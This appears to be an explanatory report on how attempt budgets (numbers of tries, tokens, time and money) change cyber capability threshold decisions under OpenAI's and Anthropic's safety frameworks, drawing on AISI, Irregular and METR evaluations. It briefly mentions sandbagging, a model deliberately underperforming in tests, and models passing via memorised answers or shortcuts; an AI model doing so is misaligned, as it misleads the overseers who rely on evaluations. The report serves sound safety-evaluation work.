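# How attempt budgets shape cyber threshold decisions in AI developers' safety frameworks

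## What is a cyber capability threshold, and what is an attempt budget?

A cyber capability threshold is the level of hacking ability at which an AI developer has committed to stronger safeguards. An attempt budget is the limit on what a model can use for each task in a test of that ability, including the number of tries, the length of each try and the money spent on them. Developers decide whether a new model has reached a threshold largely by testing it, and the attempt budget can change the result because it determines when the test stops.

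Developers set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the Forum's report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

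Most firms base their thresholds on capabilities as a workable compromise. They could instead use the amount of computation that went into training a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or the likelihood and size of the harm, which would be a more direct guide but which nobody can estimate reliably. The Forum finds that firms' cyber thresholds mostly concern whether a model can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack by itself.

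### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, using some security terms. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched.

A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. It reaches Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity level and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and execute novel strategies for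 a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's commitments differ for High and Critical models. It has committed not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, and the 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. But when it assessed GPT-6 Astra two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it still applied the same two Critical conditions.

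Both thresholds describe what a model could do in the world. Neither specifies a percentage or a test, so no test score is itself the threshold. Words like "reasonably", "many" and "hardened" also need interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum notes the same difficulty with "significant" and "meaningful" in other firms' thresholds.

### From threat model to determination

A threshold determination is a developer's formal judgement that a model is above or below a capability threshold, or that the developer cannot rule the capability out. OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes who or what might use a model's capabilities to cause severe harm, and by what steps. Threat modellers look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers now lack skill or time and a model would help them most. The threshold then describes the dangerous capability in words. Staff choose or build automated tests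 that approximate this capability, and set an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. Performance at that level suggests that the model may have reached the capability threshold itself.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may bring in expert hackers or outside evaluators. It weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The budget of the automated tests is particularly important because, if a model stays under the indicative thresholds, the group may find that it lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action, without a deep dive.

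OpenAI made all three kinds of determination within two months in 2026. In July it placed GPT-5.6 Sol above High but below Critical (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The Critical finding was a rule-out, which is a determination, based on a model's failure in tests, that it lacks a capability. The tests included a search for exploitable flaws in widely used, hardened software, and Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity against that software in standard configurations. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it tightened its security controls on that basis (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

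Each of the Astra decisions drew on expert judgement as well as test results. This fits what the Frontier Model Forum describes as current best practice, which is for firms to use several evaluations because one is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. The Forum adds that the field does not yet know which combination of evidence is enough.

### The kinds of test

Capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs, are self-contained hacking puzzles in which the model has to recover a hidden string, the flag, for example by breaking a cipher or exploiting a vulnerable server. OpenAI gives the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. It tested GPT-5.6 on 63 puzzles, which staff picked because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them even with a lot of computation. CTFs are easy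 to grade, but the model knows exactly what to look for, unlike in an attack on a real target, and it may have seen published solutions in its training data.

Vulnerability benchmarks use real, already discovered flaws. In CVE-Bench, the model must attack web applications, and OpenAI ran it without giving the model the source code or a description of the flaw. ExploitGym contains 869 known vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers the bug, and the model must turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. Benchmarks differ in whether they credit partial progress, which matters for budgets. An ExploitGym attempt that runs out of time one step short of a working exploit scores nothing, while ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives credit for 16 markers of progress.

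A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Ranges are closer to real intrusions than puzzles are, but they usually have no defenders, and AISI cautions that its own are simpler and smaller than real company networks.

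Tests of open-ended vulnerability research come closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. In VulnLMP, an internal OpenAI evaluation, the model investigates widely deployed software, including browsers, over several days and tries to turn any bugs it finds into exploits. In FrontierCyber, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model pursues concrete goals on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared route to the goal, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Failure is hardest to interpret in these tests, because nobody may know beforehand whether a solution exists or how much work it would take.

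Developers also use tests that involve people. Experts probe a model by hand, or researchers run controlled trials that compare how well people do with and without the model's help.

### What goes into an attempt budget

An attempt, also called a rollout, trial or seed, is one independent run of a model at a task from a fresh start. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, explains that testers cap what attempts may consume to keep tests affordable and comparable. The caps come in several units, and most tests combine more than one.

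| Part of the budget | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How many fresh runs the model gets at the same task | Five per flaw on ExploitBench (OpenAI) |
| Turns | Actions or tool calls in one attempt | 1,000 in Irregular's runs (AISI) |
| Tokens | Text the model may process or produce in one attempt, counted in word fragments | 50 million in AISI's runs (AISI) |
| Wall-clock time | Hours before the attempt stops | Two and six hours on ExploitGym (OpenAI) |
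| Money | The bill for running the model | About $10 for an average 50-million-token run (AISI) |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model thinks before it acts or answers | Results across several effort settings for GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
| Parallel agents | How many lines of work proceed at once | Many simultaneous investigations in VulnLMP (OpenAI) |

All of these are ways of limiting inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. They also interact. A time limit can end an attempt long before the tokens run out, and higher reasoning effort uses tokens that the model could have used for actions. A budget of 50 million tokens is far more text than a model can process at once, so AISI's scaffold compressed the earlier history so that the model could continue. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that allowing repeated submissions,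 or telling the model whether a submission was correct, changed scores on at least some benchmarks.

The caps may not match what an attacker could afford. AISI found that every 50-million-token run cost less than $60, and that runs on the hardest of Irregular's challenges cost nearly $100 each. Those are trivial sums for a criminal group. The costs add up for the tester, who has to run many tasks several times each to get a reliable score.

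A tester with a larger token budget can lengthen each attempt or run more attempts. A longer attempt lets the model build on what it has already found and gives it time to notice and fix mistakes, whereas a new attempt starts from scratch. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Twelve separate attempts at 2.5 million tokens each, the cap AISI used in earlier research on its CTF tasks, would also use 30 million tokens in total, but judging by that result, all twelve would fail.

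Extra attempts help for a different reason. A model sometimes makes an early error it can't recover from or commits to a fruitless line of attack. More tokens then only prolong the failure, while a new attempt lets the model choose a better approach. Parallel agents amount to additional attempts if they work in isolation, but they extend a single attempt if they share their findings. Scores also depend on whether testers report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, or pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

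### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

A model that breaks into a simulated network once has shown that it can, even if it fails on later attempts. A failure shows only that the ability did not appear with that scaffold and budget. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is one in five, a tester who stopped after three attempts would see no success about half the time, and might report that the model could not complete the range. Short attempts can also hide an ability. AISI points out that a fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks, so a failure there may reflect the cap more than the model's ability.

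A small budget can therefore make a capable model look incapable, but it cannot produce a success that the model was unable to achieve. The size of the budget matters most for rule-outs because they depend on what the model did not do, while a finding that a model is above a threshold draws on what it did.

Successes still need checking, because a model may have memorised the answer or found a shortcut around the intended problem. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Even a genuine success may fall well short of the threshold. One exploit does not show that a model can produce exploits of every severity in "many" hardened systems, and success on a range without defenders is weak evidence that it could succeed against a company that has them. A larger attempt budget may therefore let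 a model solve a few more tasks without changing the determination of whether it has reached the threshold.

Failures become more informative as the budget grows. If a tester keeps raising the limit and the score stops rising, the limit probably was not what held the model back, although a better scaffold might still change the result. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. When AISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges with 100 million tokens per attempt, performance was still improving at the limit, and AISI expected it to keep improving with more tokens.

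## How much does a cyber score change when only the budget changes?

A larger attempt budget can lift a score from 5% to above 40% with no change to the model or the tasks. Testers can calculate most of the effect of extra attempts if they know the model's success rate on each task. The effect of longer attempts is harder to predict. Testers learn about it by giving models very large limits and recording how far into an attempt each success comes.

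### The arithmetic of extra attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that it succeeds at least once is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this figure over its tasks. The table compares two hypothetical benchmarks on which the same model has an average success rate of 5% per attempt. On the first, it has a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt. On the second, it has a 10% chance at half the tasks and no chance at the rest.

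| Model's chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@12 | pass@30 | Highest possible pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 46% | 79% | 100% |
| 10% on half the tasks, 0% on the others | 5% | 36% | 48% | 50% |

Suppose a developer has set an indicative threshold of 40%. With one attempt per task, the model scores far below it on both benchmarks. The model crosses the threshold at the 10th attempt on the uniform benchmark and at the 16th on the mixed one, so with 12 attempts it is over on the uniform benchmark only, and with 30 it is over on both. If the threshold were 60%, the model would cross it at the 18th attempt on the uniform benchmark but never on the mixed one, however many attempts it had.

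To predict what more attempts would do, a developer therefore needs to know both the average single-attempt score and how the successes are spread across tasks. In real benchmarks, the spread is usually uneven. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short coding problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had a 28.8% chance of being solved on each attempt, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. But Codex's success rates varied widely between problems. On three that the paper prints as examples, they were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. At 0.5%, 100 attempts produce at least one success only 39% of the time.

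Testers never know p exactly, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased answer. They proposed running n attempts, where n is at least k, counting the successes c, and calculating:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Suppose a model solves a task in 2 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them miss both successes, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the 20% success rate into the simple formula gives 67%. The simple formula's estimates are too low on average, which is the wrong direction for a safety test to err in. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*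 (2025) also shows this bias in simulations.

A tester cannot reliably extrapolate from a few attempts to a larger budget. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k runs. A developer that ran each task five times can report pass@5, but any figure it gives for pass@12 depends on assumptions about success rates it did not measure.

The same problem affects tasks that the model never solved. Twelve failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only single-attempt success rates above about 22%. Thirty failures lower that limit to about 10%, but someone with a 10% chance per attempt who tries 30 times still has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

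All of this assumes that attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who apply the formula to the separate test cases of a single submission, which are not attempts. In cyber tests, parallel agents that share their findings are not independent either, nor are repeated guesses within one run. The best settings also depend on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. More varied attempts are individually worse, but it is more likely that at least one of them works. A tester who tunes the model for its single-attempt score and then adds attempts will get a lower score than the model could reach.

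Pass@k may suit some kinds of attack better than others. It credits the best of k attempts, which assumes that someone can recognize the best one. This scoring is reasonable for much of hacking, because the attacker can see whether an exploit works. It is less reasonable for an intrusion into a monitored network, where early failures may alert the defenders and make later attempts harder.

### Longer attempts

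No comparable formula predicts how a model's score will change with more tokens. Until late 2025, testers had some reason to think that extra tokens would help little. Models lost track of where they were in a task, recovered badly from failures and struggled to plan over long stretches, so a bigger budget mostly added cost without improving results.

AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true in their March 2026 study. Each tested frontier models, some from November 2025 and some older, on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, far more than testers usually allow. AISI compressed the earlier history, a method known as context compaction, and Irregular did something similar.

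Both generations of model scored higher with the larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. AISI concluded that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the token budgets typical in the field. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Irregular's runs cost under $1 on the easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would come to $10,000. A large AI developer could easily afford that, though it would have to pay again for each new model version it wanted to test.

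AISI states several limits to the findings. They cover only cyber tasks, and the two organisations could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffolds, although comparing models under the same type of scaffold suggested that the model mattered. Their runs were enough to show that scores rise with budget but too few to determine the true success rates, so the curves and their plateaus could shift with more data. Because the tasks are private, outsiders cannot judge how closely the 8% that were solved late resemble the abilities that a capability threshold describes.

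### A constant gain for each doubling

In AISI's data, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. To show why this matters for security decisions, AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. These figures are useful for working out how a log-linear curve affects a threshold.

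Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.6 doublings. The score rises by 25 points, so each doubling is worth about 5.4:

score ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)

Suppose the developer's indicative threshold is 20%. The model needs another 15 points to reach it, which takes 2.8 doublings of the budget, or about 14 million tokens in total. A tester with a 10-million-token limit would measure between 17% and 18%, below the threshold, while one with a 20-million-token limit would measure 23%, above it.

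Returns also diminish steeply as the budget grows. The first 5.4-point gain took 2 million extra tokens per attempt, while the last 5.4-point gain before the 50-million limit required 25 million. Reaching 50% would take roughly 650 million tokens if the trend continued that far. It may not, and it must eventually flatten because a score cannot exceed 100%.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench, a public set of 39 CTFs from hacking competitions, with three runs per challenge. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 86.4% with a limit of $2.10 per run. The figure falls to 76.1% if we count only successes reached before the model had spent $0.80. The score rose by about 7 percentage points per doubling of the budget, and the difference in dollars is negligible for any attacker.

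Other models in the same study gained much less from the extra money. Most of the challenges that GPT-5.5 solved cost less than the lower limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% because its safeguards refused more than 90% of the runs, not because of the budget.

### Ten models on the same tasks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* extends the evidence to ten models on AISI's 71 CTFs and five models on The Last Ones range, with all models dating from between April 2025 and April 2026. AISI's researchers reused runs from its earlier cyber work, including Folkerts and colleagues' paper on multi-step attacks, which set limits of 10 million to 100 million tokens. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens for a CTF and 100 million for the range. Models received feedback on whether they had completed the task, but no hints about partial progress.

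The researchers recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, then counted the successes within each budget. This let them draw the whole curve without rerunning the models at every budget. However, cutting off a long run at 10 million tokens is not quite the same as running a model with a 10-million-token limit, because a model informed of its limit may submit whatever it has as the limit approaches. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, saw some scores jump near the end of a run because its scaffold reminded the model to submit.

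On the CTFs, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the researchers used a weak definition of "still improving". They counted a curve as flat only if, over the last doubling, it rose by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is 0.3 points per doubling, compared with 5.4 in AISI's illustration. A model can therefore count as still improving even if its remaining gains are too small to affect a threshold determination.

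On The Last Ones, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still completing more of the 32 steps as they approached 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. This was a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested, which was still improving in that test. To tell these two kinds of plateau apart, a tester has to look at how many steps the model completed as well as the slope of its curve.

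In the same study, AISI estimates that the newest model was 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to solve a CTF of average difficulty in at least two of its attempts. On tasks that a model could solve at all, the newest needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest and succeeded more consistently, by about 22 percentage points. Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore hide more of what this year's model can do, even though the newer model uses its tokens more efficiently.

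#### One long attempt or many short ones?

A tester with 50 million tokens for a task could spend them on one long attempt or on 25 attempts of 2 million each. In AISI's illustration, the long attempt has a 30% success rate. The score from the short attempts depends on how the 5% success rate at 2 million tokens is spread across the tasks. If the model has a 5% chance at every task, 25 attempts would give a pass@25 of 72%. If it always solves the same one task in twenty and never solves the others, the score stays at 5%.

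*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the two approaches on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Splitting the full budget into ten attempts raised the average score by 28 points on a set of medical questions and by 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. It helped much less on tasks where the model has to work step by step in a software environment, as hackers do. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a command line, the gain was 6 points, and ten short attempts overtook a single long one only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens. With smaller budgets, each short attempt ended before the model had made real progress.

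Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one. The comparison did not cover the cyber tasks, but the 30-million-token minimum for completing The Last Ones suggests that one long attempt may also work better than several short ones there.

### Time horizons and the 2.5-million-token limit

AISI also expresses cyber ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* requires 80% reliability and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI set the limit this low to keep results comparable over time, and because recent models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates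 what the models can do. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

According to AISI's later analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because it exceeds the longest task AISI had reported for this suite, which would take an expert 12 hours.

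The budget also changes how fast progress seems to be. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using the 2.5-million-token limit. When AISI measured models from the past year at 50 million tokens, the trend was about 60% steeper, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. A developer that uses a small fixed budget to forecast when its models will reach a threshold could therefore predict too late a date.

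Part of the explanation is that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. For 78 CTFs and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task with the time a skilled human would need. A task that would take a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for separating the extra computation that larger tasks need from true inference scaling, in which a model does better at the same task because it uses more computation. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, expects the computation a task needs to grow in proportion to its length at first, much as the work does for humans. Beyond a certain length, which depends on the model, it expects each further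 gain to need increasing amounts of computation. The distinction is useful for ruling out a capability. If a task needs 20 million tokens of work, failure at 2.5 million is almost no evidence about the model's ability, while failure with enough tokens to finish the work several times over is much better evidence.

### Where extra budget stops helping

There is good evidence that larger budgets do not always help. AISI points to METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue at high token budgets for all software engineering tasks. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, but the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. METR concluded that the models it had compared were unlikely to gain from still larger budgets. Its tasks were mostly software engineering and AI research, with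 some cybersecurity, so this result does not contradict AISI's findings about CTFs.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped published benchmark results by release date and by the number of tokens the models used, then averaged the ten best models in each group. In every release period, using more tokens brought diminishing returns, and performance reached a plateau. The runs that used the most tokens often did not have the best scores. He wrote the analysis as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, though the views are his own.

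This is weaker evidence about cyber thresholds than it may seem, because most of the benchmarks consist of science, mathematics or reading questions, which need far less work than a network intrusion. He also compared different models that used different amounts of computation, so a model that ran for longer and scored poorly may just be a worse model. Part of his finding agrees with AISI's. A constant gain for each doubling means that each additional token adds less, and he too found that newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores level off. Plateaus on science and mathematics questions do not conflict with AISI's finding that scores on its CTFs were still rising at 50 million tokens.

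The effect of a larger budget seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the scores of six models that AISI tested all levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this view. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that letting models resubmit their answers added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not.

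Offensive hacking often gives a model good feedback, such as a program crashing or a login working, but defensive work may give less. Kassianik and colleagues also tested how well models reconstruct attacks from security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its share of the points from 73.0% to 73.9%, even though it made hundreds more tool calls. The search for unknown vulnerabilities, which is very important for OpenAI's Critical threshold, could fall in between. A working exploit is easy to recognise, but a model may search for days without any sign of whether it is getting closer.

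The scaffold can also cause a plateau. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides how to use its remaining computation. On four benchmarks outside cybersecurity, it kept improving over budget ranges in which simpler agents often levelled off. The blogger joelbkr observes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that a single attempt typically stops improving after a while, even on a logarithmic scale, but that a larger number of shorter, independent attempts can keep raising the score. The tester therefore has to vary both the length and the number of attempts before treating a plateau as the model's limit.

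### Using cost per success to choose a budget

Larger budgets cost more and may eventually add nothing to the score, so testers need a way to decide where to stop. Many try to run a model until its score levels off. METR (2026) points out that this amounts to reporting the score at the highest reasonable level of spending, and that it gives no clear answer if the score never levels off. Scores on AISI's cyber tasks usually don't level off.

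Irregular has proposed cost per success as a guide, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. If a model makes 20 attempts at $5 each and succeeds in four, the cost per success is $25. A tester can use this figure to estimate what an attacker should expect to pay for one successful attack of that kind.

AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success at different budgets for their harder challenges and found that it was lowest at intermediate budgets. With a very small budget, the model hardly ever succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as longer attempts begin to succeed, then rises again because most of the extra spending only prolongs attempts that were going to fail anyway. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to estimate capability as fully as possible without overspending.

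The budget that needs the fewest tokens per success is the most efficient, but the score at that budget can be a poor guide to how capable a model is. In AISI's illustration, a model's score rises from 5% to 30% as the budget grows. If successful attempts stop when they succeed and failed ones use the whole budget, the model needs the fewest tokens per success, about 36 million, when the limit is about 3 million tokens per attempt. Its score at that limit is only 8%. At 50 million tokens per attempt, the score is 30%, but each success takes more than three times as many tokens. A tester who chose the most efficient budget would place the model far below a 20% threshold that it could cross at 14 million tokens per attempt.

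The measured results for DeepSeek v4 Flash show the same thing on a smaller scale. Kassianik and colleagues put its cost per solved challenge at $1.03 with the $0.80 limit and $1.45 with the $2.10 limit. The lower limit was more efficient, but it left out about four of the 39 challenges that the model could solve. Solving those four took roughly $4.60 each in extra spending, which is several times the average but still trivial for anyone who wanted the result.

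So for a threshold determination, the rising side of the cost curve matters more than its lowest point. A criminal who will accept any victim may stop where successes are cheapest, but a state that wants to get into one particular network has reason to keep spending long after that. METR describes a more suitable measure, the least spending needed to reach a fixed target score. In AISI's illustration, a 20% score would require 14 million tokens per attempt. A developer could then compare that spending with what the attackers in its threat model can afford. The measure has no finite value if the model cannot reach the target at any price, and a tester with a limited budget may not be able to tell whether the target is unreachable or only requires more spending.

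Readers often cannot make such comparisons from published results. AISI's researchers looked at 61 sources that reported scores on the benchmarks they studied, most of them outside cybersecurity. Of these sources, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no turn limit. AISI is now working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the budget grows. It is also trying to forecast high-budget scores from runs with smaller budgets, but it is not yet known whether this can work.

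## What do the frameworks say about how much a test must spend?

Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a minimum number of attempts, tokens or dollars for a cyber test. OpenAI commits to matching what an attacker could get out of the model, and its staff decide how large a test budget that requires. Anthropic once had a numerical rule for elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability in a test, but dropped it in 2024. The EU's code of practice for AI developers addresses test budgets more directly than either company's framework but also gives no figure.

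### OpenAI's promise to match the attacker

OpenAI wants its tests to show nearly everything that the attacker in its threat model could get a new model to do. Testers therefore use the most capable system settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. They also adjust for the access an attacker would have. If OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights, for example, testers might fine-tune the model first, because attackers could do the same.

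The commitment on settings presumably covers reasoning effort, but it does not clearly cover the number or length of attempts. A tester could use the highest reasoning effort and the best scaffold, allow only one attempt with a small token limit, and still have taken every measure on the list. Whether such a test met the broader aim would depend on the adversary in the threat model, since an amateur with $50 and an intelligence agency with millions would get very different results from the same model. OpenAI's published cyber thresholds do not give the adversary's budget. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 framework, finds the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high.

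OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do and commits to taking that uncertainty into account, but it does not explain how. It is more specific about sandbagging, where a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use. In that case, it plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to use "a conservative upper bound" on the model's results. Under a similar rule for budgets, testers would estimate the highest score that a plausible attacker's spending could produce and compare it with the indicative threshold.

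OpenAI's framework requires new testing for every frontier model the company plans to release, and for agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff will use them. It also requires new testing when an existing model's deployment changes significantly or an update makes the model much more capable than expected. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI says it follows improvements in elicitation and reassesses its tests "as needed". The framework does not list cheaper inference as a reason to retest, although lower prices let an attacker with the same budget buy more attempts with an unchanged model.

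OpenAI also has a reason to limit the resources that routine tests use. It releases models more often than before, so it wants automated tests that can keep pace, with occasional deep dives to check those tests.

A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It divides cyber capability into three tiers, and the top two closely follow High and Critical. The middle tier adds a reference to substantial help to "small organizations", which gives testers a rough idea of whose budget to match. Its examples also include consistent performance across operations, so a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts might fall short of this tier even though its pass@200 would look impressive.

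OpenAI says it applies safety margins and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also notes that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that a good result does not prove the model has it. Such tests are most informative when the model fails, but failure is also the result most likely to mislead when the budget is small. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning might no longer hold. An attacker with a much larger budget than the tester would be a natural condition to include.

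### Anthropic's move away from fixed rules

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If the 1% refers to training compute, a model that cost $100 million to train would have had an elicitation budget of $1 million. That could pay for 10,000 attempts at $100 each, although elicitation also includes fine-tuning and other work.

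Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024. It instead required testers to match the "expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. This requirement was close to OpenAI's. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science was not mature enough for it to specify exactly how large a buffer should be.

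At the same time, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests under the old rules had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which a tester runs several attempts and keeps the best one (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low, and began to track such gaps systematically. One round of tests had also finished three days after the three-month deadline because staff were still improving the elicitation. Anthropic extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. A fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training computation with improvements in algorithms, would also trigger a new assessment.

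Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, and the policy no longer has a general rule on elicitation. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

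The Frontier Model Forum's report, published 11 days before Anthropic rewrote its policy, gives Anthropic's cyber threshold as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The new policy has no such threshold for a test to rule out. Anthropic still assesses cyber risk, but under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law on frontier AI.

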